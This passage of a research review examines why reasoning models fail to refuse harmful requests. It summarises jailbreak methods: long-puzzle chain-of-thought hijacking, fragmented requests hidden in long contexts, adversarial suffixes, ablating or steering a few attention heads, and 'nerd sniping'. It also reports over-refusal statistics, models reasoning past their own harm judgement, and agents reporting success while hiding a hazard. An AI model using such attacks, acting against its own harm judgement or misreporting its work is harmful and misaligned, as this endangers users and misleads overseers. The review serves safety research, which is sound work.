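The most direct evidence for refusal dilution comes from measuring R at different trace lengths. Qwen3-14B produced up to 47,000 tokens of reasoning while solving a puzzle. The researchers cut text from the middle of this reasoning to make versions of about 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens. They put each version after a prompt containing the puzzle and an instruction, and measured R at the last token. The instruction was harmless, openly harmful, or harmful and wrapped in an old role-play jailbreak.

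For both kinds of harmful instruction, R in the late layers fell as the trace grew. A smaller test on gpt-oss-20b, with 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, showed a weaker trend in the same direction. These experiments isolate length much better than the attacks do, because the prompt stays the same and only the amount of reasoning changes. However, the shortest version keeps only about 2% of the original reasoning and has a large gap in the middle, so the model wouldn't normally write such a trace.

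The bigger problem is that the researchers measured R before the part of the trace where the model considers the instruction. They split the trace into that part and an earlier one where the model solves the puzzle, and measured R at the end of the earlier part. A weak refusal signal there may just mean that the model hasn't got to the request yet.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found that refusal signals change a lot over the course of a response. They studied six reasoning models from the Qwen family and measured how much each layer increased the model's preference for refusal words over compliance words, comparing harmful with harmless prompts. The increase was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning trace. Just before the first word of the answer, it jumped to a median of 16.76, summed over the layers. With reasoning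 switched off, the median at that point was a similar 13.94.

Information about harm remained readable throughout the trace, but it was weaker in the middle and recovered at the end. Weng and colleagues suggest that a model in the middle of its reasoning has to represent a lot of task content, which dilutes the harm signal without removing it. If so, the dilution may be temporary. They didn't vary puzzle length, so the signal could still fail to recover after a very long puzzle. Measuring R just before the answer, at each of the six trace lengths, would show whether the signal recovers.

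Two other studies suggest that measuring the refusal signal partway through a response can mislead. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that words typical of refusals become less likely in the late layers at the start of a trace, even when the model goes on to refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models in which a probe's refusal score drops suddenly at the very end of the trace, and it links the drop to a few attention heads. Dilution should build up gradually, so it can't easily explain such a sudden change.

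*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* also compared the refusal component between successful and failed attacks. But the paper measured it at the last token of the complete response, after the model had already helped or refused, so any difference could be a result of the answer rather than its cause.

### The attention ratio

The researchers tested whether attention moves away from the request as the trace grows. They divided the attention on the harmful words in the prompt by the attention on the puzzle in the prompt. This ratio fell from 0.190 with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with about 4,000, the longest trace their hardware allowed in this test.

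The ratio can't measure dilution in the sense of the earlier calculation. In any one head, each weight is exp(s) divided by the same total, so the total cancels:

attention ratio = (sum of exp(s) over the harmful words) / (sum of exp(s) over the puzzle).

Both sums cover fixed parts of the prompt, so extra reasoning reduces them in the same proportion and leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio can fall only if the scores change so that the head gives the request less weight relative to the puzzle.

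This seems to have happened, although the change was small. A fall from 0.190 to 0.158 would result if the scores of the harmful words dropped by about 0.18 relative to those of the puzzle. If all tokens scored equally, a trace four times as long could cut the request's share of attention to roughly a quarter. The ratio is designed to exclude this potentially larger effect.

A model that is deep in a puzzle may well attend more to the puzzle's clues and less to an instruction it doesn't need yet. This is closer to a shift of focus than to dilution, and it might reverse once the model turns to the instruction. The researchers also mapped attention at the start of the harmful answer in ten successful attacks, and found that most of it went to the harmless reasoning. That is the right point to examine, but most of the text by then is harmless reasoning, so a long response that ends in a refusal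 would probably show the same pattern. Comparing these maps with maps of failed attacks would be more informative.

### Switching off attention heads

To test whether the shift in attention matters, the researchers selected 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the trace got longer. When they switched these heads off, the refusal component no longer distinguished harmful from harmless instructions. Switching off six of the selected heads had a stronger effect than switching off six random ones. Among the selected heads, those in earlier layers mattered more than those in later layers.

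The random control shows that the result isn't just general damage to the model. The refusal component depends on heads that attend less to the request during a long puzzle. But switching off a head removes everything it does, whereas the puzzle only moved some of its attention, so a 17% fall in the ratio could have a far smaller effect. The researchers also measured the effect on the refusal component, not on how often the model refused.

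Chat models without reasoning can also rely on a few attention heads to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that switching off a small share of the heads in four such models greatly increased harmful answers. In Llama 2, several kinds of jailbreak reduced the combined contribution of the eight most important heads to the refusal direction. Many attacks may therefore weaken the same heads, whether or not they add much text. Other heads seem more resistant, since *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found some that keep responding to harmful content while jailbreak text suppresses the rest.

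### Adding length and nothing else

If length alone weakens refusal, irrelevant text should make an openly harmful request more likely to succeed. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks that were otherwise unchanged. For the main results, they placed random tokens after the task.

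GPT-4.1 nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate instead fell from about 80%, but the paper gives its final rate as about 10% in one place and about half the original rate in another. GPT-5 refused very often at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding and more often near the limit of its context window.

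Only Grok 4 Fast shows the large drop in refusals that dilution predicts, and this wasn't much use to an attacker because the model's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, even on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's refusals rose, but this may not reflect caution. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and the model's score on harmless tasks halved over the same range.

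These results make it unlikely that length alone weakens refusal in most models, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that random text often made jailbreak prompts less successful. But they don't test the exact claim in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*. The padding was in the prompt and gave the model nothing to do, whereas a puzzle makes the model write thousands of tokens unrelated to the request. A closer test would compare refusal rates for an undisguised request placed after a long puzzle and after an equally long text that the model only has to read.

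### Attention slipping

Attention can also move away from a request when the length of the prompt stays the same. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, studied an attack that adds a string of 60 tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model complies. They tried it on four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them given a long trace to write. For each head, they calculated

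attention rate = attention to the request with the added text / attention to the request alone.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. The string had 60 tokens throughout, so this fall must come from the change in tokens, not their number. The number of tokens may explain the smaller initial drop from 1 to 0.8.

Arditi and colleagues had seen something similar in a small Qwen model. They added either an attack string or a random string of the same length to 128 harmful instructions. The attack string lowered the refusal component to about the level of harmless instructions, while the random string left it high. In the eight heads that contributed most to refusal, attention moved from the instruction to the attack string. They examined only one string and one model, but the random control separates the effect of content from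 that of length more cleanly than any of the puzzle experiments do.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with two other kinds of jailbreak, one that rewrites the text around the request and one that fills the prompt with example conversations. They replaced part of the jailbreak text with a placeholder, and as they gradually restored the text, the attack success rate rose and attention to the request fell. These could still be separate effects of the same text, since a jailbreak that gets a model to comply might also happen to draw attention away from the request.

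Their proposed defence, *attention sharpening*, divides the attention scores for the prompt by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax, which widens the differences between them. It keeps the total attention on the prompt the same. In the earlier example with 20,000 harmless tokens, a score advantage of 3 gives the request 2.0% of the attention. With T = 0.5, the advantage becomes 6 and the share rises to 28.7%. But if the harmless tokens score higher than the request, sharpening reduces the request's share further.

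Hu and colleagues tested the defence on prompts that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate without it was 100% by design. Sharpening lowered the rate to 51% on average, ranging from 28% for Gemma 2 to 75% for Mistral 7B. It made ordinary answers slightly worse. GPT-4 preferred them to an older OpenAI model's answers 80.72% of the time, down from 83.15% without sharpening. Sharpening needs no extra computing time or memory.

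The drop in attack success doesn't prove that the models refused because they attended to the request again. Hu and colleagues point out that sharpening can also concentrate attention on the jailbreak text, so that the model misses the harmful request and writes something harmless. Both outcomes count as failed attacks, but only a refusal would support the idea that the models had failed to refuse earlier because they lost attention to the request. Counting refusals and misunderstandings separately would help test that idea.

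Other tests have found limits to what attention explains. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examined why an internal score for harmfulness ranked successful jailbreaks in the wrong order. Jailbreak text drew attention away from a fixed 13-token part of the prompt, whose share fell from 0.383 to 0.225, but correcting for this didn't fix the ranking. Prompt length explained only 4% of the variation in the scores. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) studied harmful text inside images. In a Qwen model, the harmful part received about the same share of attention whatever the surrounding pictures showed, so competition for attention couldn't explain why some versions of the attack worked better.

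### Harmful words in the prompt and in the trace

A reasoning model's answer draws on both the prompt and the trace. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, measured attention to each separately in Qwen3-8B. They collected 100 jailbreak attempts based on role-plays, fictional scenarios and reasoning tasks, and judged by hand that 42 had succeeded. For each one, they calculated the share of the answer's attention to the prompt that went to harmful words, and the equivalent share for the trace.

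In successful attempts, the model attended less to harmful words in the prompt but more to harmful words in the trace. In the example pair of cases from Lin and colleagues, harmful words received 4.3% of the attention to the prompt when the model refused and 2.7% when it complied. Their share of the attention to the trace was 0.7% when it refused and 6.8% when it complied.

Refusal dilution predicts the lower figure for the prompt but not the higher figure for the trace, at least if dilution means that the harmful content becomes less prominent. In the successful cases, the model restated or developed that content in its reasoning and used it to write the answer. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker signs of harm in the prompt let the request get past the model's first check, after which the harmful content gradually builds up in the trace.

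The direction of cause is uncertain for both figures. A harmful answer has to draw on the harmful details in the trace, while a refusal doesn't, so high attention to those details may be an effect of complying. The prompts also differed, and the successful ones may have contained fewer or better disguised harmful words, which would lower the share of attention those words received in the prompt even if the model treated each word the same way.

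## When the model works out the harm but does not refuse

A trace that restates a harmful request shows that the model has worked out what the user wants, but not that it has judged the request harmful. Suppose a user gives the cake model a long document about a village bakery, with the ingredients of a sponge cake on one page and the baking time on another, and asks for a summary of the baker's method. If the model writes out a recipe, any of three things may have gone wrong:

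- A missed goal: the model never noticed that the pieces add up to a recipe.
- A missed harm: it noticed, but didn't recognize the recipe as something to refuse.
- An overridden judgement: it recognized that it should refuse, and wrote the recipe anyway.

In the decision scheme, a missed goal and a missed harm both leave the estimate of harm, p, too low. In an overridden judgement, p is high, but either the threshold is higher still or p doesn't affect the answer. Telling a model to check for harm may help if it has missed the harm, but probably not if it has already checked and gone ahead.

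Attack success rates can't tell these failures apart. Let c be the share of harmful requests whose goal the model works out, j the share of those goals that it judges harmful, and h the share of goals judged harmful that it helps with anyway. If the model always helps when it sees no harm and never helps with a goal it hasn't worked out, the success rate is

c × [(1 − j) + j × h].

With invented figures, this is 60% when c = 0.6 and j = 0, when c = 1, j = 0.4 and h = 0, and when c = 1, j = 1 and h = 0.6. (The formula simplifies missed goals, since a model could solve the baker's arithmetic without noticing that the solution is a recipe.)

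Researchers can estimate c by hiding harmless goals in the same way and checking whether the model finds them. They can estimate j by asking the model about the harm in a separate question, reading its trace, or training a probe on its internal states. A separate question, as in ManagerBench, shows only what the model can recognize. A trace may omit a judgement that influenced the answer or contain one that didn't. A probe can detect information about harm that the model never uses.

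### Harmful requests in fragments

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, each in four forms. One form stated the request in full. The others split it into two complementary pieces, three pieces that built on one another, or four pieces that left an intermediate idea for the model to infer. The pieces came alone or scattered through old books in contexts of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question, which didn't mention the harmful goal.

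A judge scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and any score below 5 counted as safe. When requests were stated in full, the models responded safely an average of 100% of the time with no added text, 96% with 16,000 added tokens and 95% with 64,000. For fragmented requests, the averages were 55%, 43% and 42%. The table gives the percentage of safe responses for eight of the models, averaged over the three fragmented forms.

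| Model | Stated in full, 64,000 tokens | Fragments, no added text | Fragments, 16,000 tokens | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99 | 89 | 67 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
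| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |

Newer models have since replaced most of these. The gap also appeared in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, which are not reasoning models.

Length explains only a small part of the gap between full and fragmented requests. The average gap was already 44 points with no added text, grew to 53 points at 16,000 tokens, and was still 53 at 64,000. If harmless text gradually diluted the refusal signal, the rate of safe responses should have dropped further between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. It did for the gpt-oss models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Qwen3-Next responded safely more often with added text than without it.

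The result held for three models on all 520 AdvBench requests. It also held for the two gpt-oss models on 100 HarmBench requests, though the gap was smaller. At 64,000 tokens, the gap for gpt-oss-120b was 22 points on HarmBench and 58 on AdvBench.

### Whether the models missed the goal

To test whether models could reconstruct a goal from its parts, Fu and colleagues split up harmless goals in the same way. gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash each reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every length. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 5%, so each test may have used as few as 20 goals. The models could evidently reconstruct the harmless goals, but this doesn't prove that they did so equally often when the goal was harmful.

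When a model fails to work out the harmful goal, its safety figure goes up, so such failures can't explain why the figures are low. A model that misunderstands the fragments usually gives a useless answer, which the judge scores below 5, and any score below 5 counts as safe. That includes a score of 4, which means the response contained prohibited content but didn't directly fulfill the request. Refusals were therefore probably rarer than safe scores.

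The same scoring may overstate the models' safety on requests stated in full. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b answered only 75% of harmless requests correctly when a single passage contained the full request. It responded safely to 99% of harmful requests, but some of those responses may have been safe because the model overlooked the request.

A bigger problem is that the fragments contained more than the request. Fu and colleagues allowed the model that wrote them to include specific technical details, so the fragments could hold much of the harmful answer, and the tested model only had to combine them. When the prompt stated the request in full, the tested model had to supply the answer itself. Models may be more willing to summarize material they are given than to write new instructions, whether or not they have to infer the goal. Fu and colleagues don't list this difference among the study's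 limitations. The difference also affects how much an attacker gains, since anyone who can write such fragments already has much of the answer.

Another experiment partly avoids the problem, because it kept the fragments the same and changed only the distance between them. gpt-oss-120b responded safely 86% of the time when the fragments were side by side and 68% when they were scattered through the text. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 74% and 72%. Having to connect distant fragments seems to weaken refusal in gpt-oss-120b but hardly at all in gpt-oss-20b. Whether the fragments were near the beginning, middle or end of the text made little difference to gpt-oss-120b.

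### Missed harm and reasoning effort

Fu and colleagues also labelled the failures of gpt-oss-20b, run at three levels of reasoning effort, by reading its traces. The table gives the results for fragmented requests at 16,000 tokens.

| Effort | Average trace length | Safe responses | Harm not recognized | Warned but helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
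| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model seemed to miss the harm in most failures, and such failures became much rarer as effort rose. Cases where the model warned about the harm but still helped fell less steeply, from 20.3% to 10.0%. But the model also recognized harm more often at higher effort, so there were more cases where it could recognize the harm and still help. If every safe response came from recognizing the harm, the model helped in 74% of the cases it recognized at low effort, 23% at medium and 12% at high. The true shares are probably higher, because some safe responses were just failed attempts to answer. Still, the figures suggest that more reasoning helped the model both recognize harm and act on that recognition.

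A low-effort trace of 311 characters is only about fifty words, so the model may have recognised the harm without writing it down. In that case, some of the failures labelled as missed harm were cases where the model complied despite recognising it.

gpt-oss-120b also became safer with more effort, especially in long contexts. Its safe responses rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high with 64,000 tokens, and from 72% to 91% and 92% with no added text. At low effort it did worst on the requests split into four pieces, and these gained the most from extra effort. Fu and colleagues suggest that working out the goal and recognizing its harm may compete for a limited reasoning budget, as the overload hypothesis would predict. But a model that needs to write out the goal before it can judge it would show the same pattern without any competition.

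A system prompt that told models to consider the harm of the combined information raised the share of safe responses from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. The prompt didn't reveal the goal, so the models must have been able to work it out in most of the cases that changed. This suggests that the main failure was not noticing the harm, though the prompt may also have made the models more willing to refuse. On harmless but sensitive questions, over-refusal rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for gpt-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 3.3% to 1.7% for GPT-4.1.

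Safety training on ordinary harmful requests carried over only partly to fragmented ones. Fu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and two versions of it with extra safety training, SafePath and STAR-1. Both versions responded safely to every request stated in full, compared with 72% for the original. When the requests were fragmented, SafePath responded safely to 82% and STAR-1 to 55%, compared with 34% for the original. But over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 41.2% for SafePath and 36.4% for STAR-1.

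### Models that recognize harm when asked

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven open reasoning models could classify requests as harmful or harmless. They did so almost perfectly, about as well as ordinary chat models. But when given the same kind of requests as instructions, the reasoning models gave harmful help far more often than the chat models did. The paper attributes this to the traces used in reasoning training, which go straight from understanding a problem to solving it, with no step for deciding whether to solve it.

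This comparison can't show whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. In and colleagues therefore also told the models to analyse the user's intent before answering, but many harmful responses remained. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter model asked for a sexist email wrote that such an email would be unethical and illegal, then that it would proceed because the user had asked for it.

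An experiment with no attacker and no disguise separates the failures more clearly. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In one task, the agent must book a spa session for a client. One page says the session uses a hot tub at 40 °C, and another says the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page mentions the conflict. A harmless version lowers the tub to 32 °C, and a third version adds a sentence stating the conflict to the user's instruction. There were 600 such scenarios, and the booking site's log recorded which pages the agent opened and what it booked, so the main results didn't depend on a judge.

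The general-purpose open and lower-cost models took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether reasoning was on. When the user stated the conflict, the range was 1.1% to 22.0%. The models were able to do the work, completing at least 91.8% of the harmless tasks, and they opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs where the task led there. They also recognized the harm when Zhou and colleagues asked about the same pages in a separate question.

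With reasoning on, the models often recognized the harm during the task too. A DeepSeek model wrote out the conflict in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs and then confirmed the booking. The other reasoning models examined did so in 50% to 69% of theirs. The agents then reported success to the user without mentioning the problem. As far as the traces can show, most of these failures occurred because the model acted against its own judgement.

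The weakness may not be specific to safety. In a control experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits. Budget facts on the screen also often failed to influence the agents, slightly more often than safety facts did. The same warning also stopped agents far more often when it appeared in the user's instruction than when it appeared on the screen. Agents may have learned to give less weight to text they find while working, which would protect them from an attacker's planted instructions but could also make them ignore a true warning.

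Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, partly because they did less overall. Three of the five configurations tested completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless tasks. But GPT-6.1-sol at low effort completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks and took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs.

### Harm signals that survive an attack

Measurements inside models also show that a model can recognize harm without refusing. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe detected danger at layer 20, a middle layer, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Later layers could decide the outcome, since skipping one of them turned a refusal into harmful help in six cases.

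*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) offers one reason why a model can recognise harm without refusing. The researchers copied parts of the internal state of OLMo-3, an open model, between matched prompts and measured the effect on its judgements of harm and on its refusals. As they copied more of the state, the effect on judgements rose to 0.66 on their scale, but the effect on refusals levelled off at about 0.25. Refusal in this model seems to use only part of the information behind its judgement of harm. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests whose harm lay in the user's intent, so models that refuse more reliably may differ.

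*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* traced the signals to individual attention heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. The researchers started with about 10,000 attack prompts and kept only those where the model refused the plain request but helped under the attack, which left 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. They then measured each head's contribution to the refusal direction on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successful attacks.

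Of the 416 attention heads analysed in Llama 3, 80 distinguished harmful from harmless requests and changed little under attack. Another 17, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more to refusal under attack than for the plain request, and 21, mostly in the first four layers, contributed less. Llama 2 showed a similar division.

The researchers then pushed the outputs of the weakened heads away from refusal while the model processed plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 8B and 81.6% in Llama 2 7B. Changing 20 or 21 random heads raised it to only 4.0% in Llama 3 and 10.2% in Llama 2. Changing a few heads is therefore enough to remove most refusals in these models. Real attacks may not work the same way, because the intervention subtracted a fixed amount from each head's output and could have a stronger effect than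 any prompt.

Refusal seems to depend on more heads in larger models. In Llama 3 70B, changing eight heads raised the success rate only from 6% to about 7%, while changing about 40 raised it to 97%. This test used only 50 requests.

The surviving signals are weaker evidence of recognized harm than they first appear. In the heads whose contribution grew under attack, the growth came mainly from the words of the jailbreak and little from those of the original request. These heads may be responding to suspicious wording, which an ordinary puzzle or sum would contain less of. The models are also small and old by current standards, apart from the 70-billion-parameter one in the smaller test, and none of them writes a reasoning trace. A reasoning model could still write down that the request is harmful, which would give a surviving signal more chances to affect the answer.

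The researchers built a detector that reads signals like these before the model starts to answer. It works without training the model and averages the strongest signals from a large set of heads, not only those that survived attacks. They measured its performance with F1, which accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Across ten collections of prompts, the detector scored 0.888 on Llama 3 8B, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a separate model trained to screen prompts. On Gemma 2B, it scored 0.853, compared with 0.470 for the model's own refusals.

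False alarms remain a serious problem. The detector flagged 58% of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, compared with the 67% that Llama 3 8B refused by itself. The detector also needs access to the model's internal states, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

### Self-jailbreak

A reasoning model can also reach a correct judgement and then reason its way out of it. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, call this self-jailbreak. They collected reasoning traces from several open models on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. They divided each trace into three stages, in which the model identifies a risk, analyses it, and decides how to respond. One automated judge labelled harmful answers, and another checked whether the model had identified the risk.

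Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In most of the other cases, the model missed the harm. Missed harm was far more common in the low-effort results of Fu and colleagues. The WildJailbreak prompts may have made the harm easier to notice than scattered fragments did, and the longer traces gave models more room to mention it.

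Identifying a risk was clearly not enough to prevent DeepSeek-R1 from giving harmful help, but the 93.7% alone doesn't show whether it had any effect on the answer. Judging that would also require the share of refusals in which the model identified a risk. If it identified one in about 94% of all traces, the figure would be the same even if doing so had no effect.

In 57% to 59% of self-jailbreaks, depending on the model, the reasoning in the trace was that a warning would make the answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, it was that the user had a harmless purpose, such as study. The remaining 2% to 5% involved faulty logic, often where the prompt set contradictory conditions. Two human experts largely agreed with the automated labels, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85.

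These kinds of self-jailbreak affect different parts of the decision scheme. A model that relies on a warning treats the answer as less harmful, which lowers H and so raises the threshold. A harmless reading of the user's purpose lowers p instead, so the model can recognize the harm early in its trace and deny it by the end. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found such a change in models further trained on harmless reasoning tasks, whose internal estimate of harm fell as they reasoned, without any adversarial prompt.

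A charitable reading can be correct, because most people who ask an ambiguous question probably have a harmless purpose. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that labels behaviour in reasoning traces, is meant to distinguish cases where a model openly weighs the reasons from cases where it reads the request charitably only to justify going ahead. In practice, the same sentence about a curious student could fit either case.

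The argument in the trace may also be a rationalization, since in some models the outcome is often settled within the first few sentences. Mao and colleagues tested the trace's influence by switching reasoning off. All three Qwen3 models gave harmful answers more often with reasoning on, and in the largest the rate rose from 30.9% to 41.5%. This suggests that the trace contributes to the failure, though it doesn't show that self-persuasion in particular is responsible.

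One remedy, Chain-of-Guardrail, trains a model on corrected versions of its own traces. The first variant of the method keeps the part where the model notices the risk and rewrites the analysis and decision that follow. The second keeps the whole flawed trace and adds a self-check at the end. Training for the second covers only the self-check and the answer, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate the flawed reasoning. When training covered the flawed reasoning too, the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak was 22.4% instead of 8.0%.

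The table compares the remedy with three other training methods on Qwen3-32B. The safety column averages attack success rates on five tests, and the reasoning column averages accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and coding.

| Training | Attack success rate | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 39.8% | 85.8% |
| Chain-of-Guardrail, rewritten traces | 6.1% | 84.9% |
| Chain-of-Guardrail, added self-check | 9.9% | 83.6% |
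| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0% |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0% |
| SafePath | 28.2% | 72.7% |

The rewritten traces gave the best result on both measures. Correcting only the steps that go wrong seems to preserve more of the model's ability than the other methods. The remedy was weakest on prompts that an automated attack had rewritten, which still succeeded 17% of the time, down from 80%. Those prompts came from an attack on a different model, so an attack tuned to the corrected model might succeed more often.

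Mao and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, although they built their training data entirely from harmful requests. High reasoning scores don't rule out over-refusal, because a mathematics problem gives a model little reason to refuse. SafePath and STAR-1 made a smaller model refuse more than a third of the harmless requests in Fu and colleagues' test, and Chain-of-Guardrail could have a similar effect that its published scores would not show.

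## Whether longer reasoning strengthens or weakens refusal

Chain-of-Guardrail is based on the idea that training can make a reasoning trace support refusal. OpenAI had already applied this idea in 2024, when it taught its first reasoning models to think about the company's safety rules before answering. If that works, a model that reasons for longer should be better at refusing harmful requests, even when they are hidden behind a benign task. Later experiments have produced mixed results on this.

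### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) traces both jailbreaks and over-refusal to two features of earlier safety training. Chat models had to respond without first reasoning through borderline requests. They also had to infer the safety rules from labelled examples, because developers never showed them the rules.

OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It put the relevant safety rules into the system prompt and collected responses whose traces discussed those rules. It then deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the resulting examples, which taught it to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from a grader that had access to the rules. If the cake model were trained this way, it might recall in its trace that it mustn't give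 cake recipes in any form, notice that the baker's exercise amounts to one, and decline.

In an example OpenAI published, its reasoning model o1 decoded a request written in a simple letter code, noted that the user was trying to trick it, and refused.

In its safety report on o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, a chat model. On a difficult set of harmful requests, o1 responded safely 92% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. On XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, o1 answered slightly more of the prompts (94% versus 92.4%). On prompts that combined text and images, o1 responded safely slightly less often than GPT-4o (96% versus 99%) but answered 96% of the harmless prompts, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

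These good results are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning length, because the two models differed in training and ability as well as in whether they wrote a trace. o1 might have refused more reliably even without a trace because it had learned the rules. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models without such training, and expected new ones to target the trace. The long puzzles in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* later worked well against o4-mini, a successor to o1.

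Smaller models can learn the same habit by imitating the traces of stronger ones. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small chat models this way, using seven teachers. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave harmful help on some prompts. When the researchers sampled eight responses per prompt, many of the prompts that had drawn harmful help on a single try got a safe response more than half the time.

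When a student model gave unsafe responses, its internal state was closer to that of the chat model it had started from. Picking the response furthest from the chat model's state, out of eight, reduced attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three collections of prompts. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge. The chat model's behavior apparently persists beneath the new reasoning and sometimes overrides it. Extra computation helped these models when it was used to generate several traces rather than a longer one.

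### More computation against attacks

A better test changes the amount of reasoning and keeps the model the same. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI did this with the older models o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Many of their tests used arithmetic. The prompt told the model to ignore all text between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer, so no judge was needed to tell whether an attack had worked.

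The attacks included long lists of examples showing the wrong behavior, and an automated attacker that learned from up to 25 attempts. In most cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. For some goals the rate rose first, probably because a model that reasoned very little couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction.

Results on harmful requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 such requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. More reasoning improved this score almost steadily. But when an automated attacker could reword the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

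Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker usually began by removing the signs of bad intent, which left a question that OpenAI's rules might allow the model to answer, while the judge still compared the answer with the original request. If so, some of the successful attacks weren't failures of the model. In the decision scheme, more reasoning can't raise p, the estimate of harm, when the prompt contains no evidence of harm. Longer reasoning should therefore help much less against a cover that removes the evidence than against one that only encodes it.

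Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were testing. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

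Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, so more reasoning made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Prompts reused from other levels also succeeded less often as the reasoning level rose, but this decline probably exaggerates the benefit of more reasoning, because the prompts tried at level 1 had all worked against a more resistant model at higher levels, while those tried at level 5 all came from lower levels.

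Two of the exceptions matter for cover tasks. Some prompts made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. Others made it reason more, and at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and describe the model as stuck in unproductive loops. Their automated attacker sometimes found prompts that used up the model's reasoning on matters unrelated to the rules, which is roughly what a long puzzle does. But a confusing prompt could cause both the long trace and the failure, in which case shortening the trace wouldn't help.

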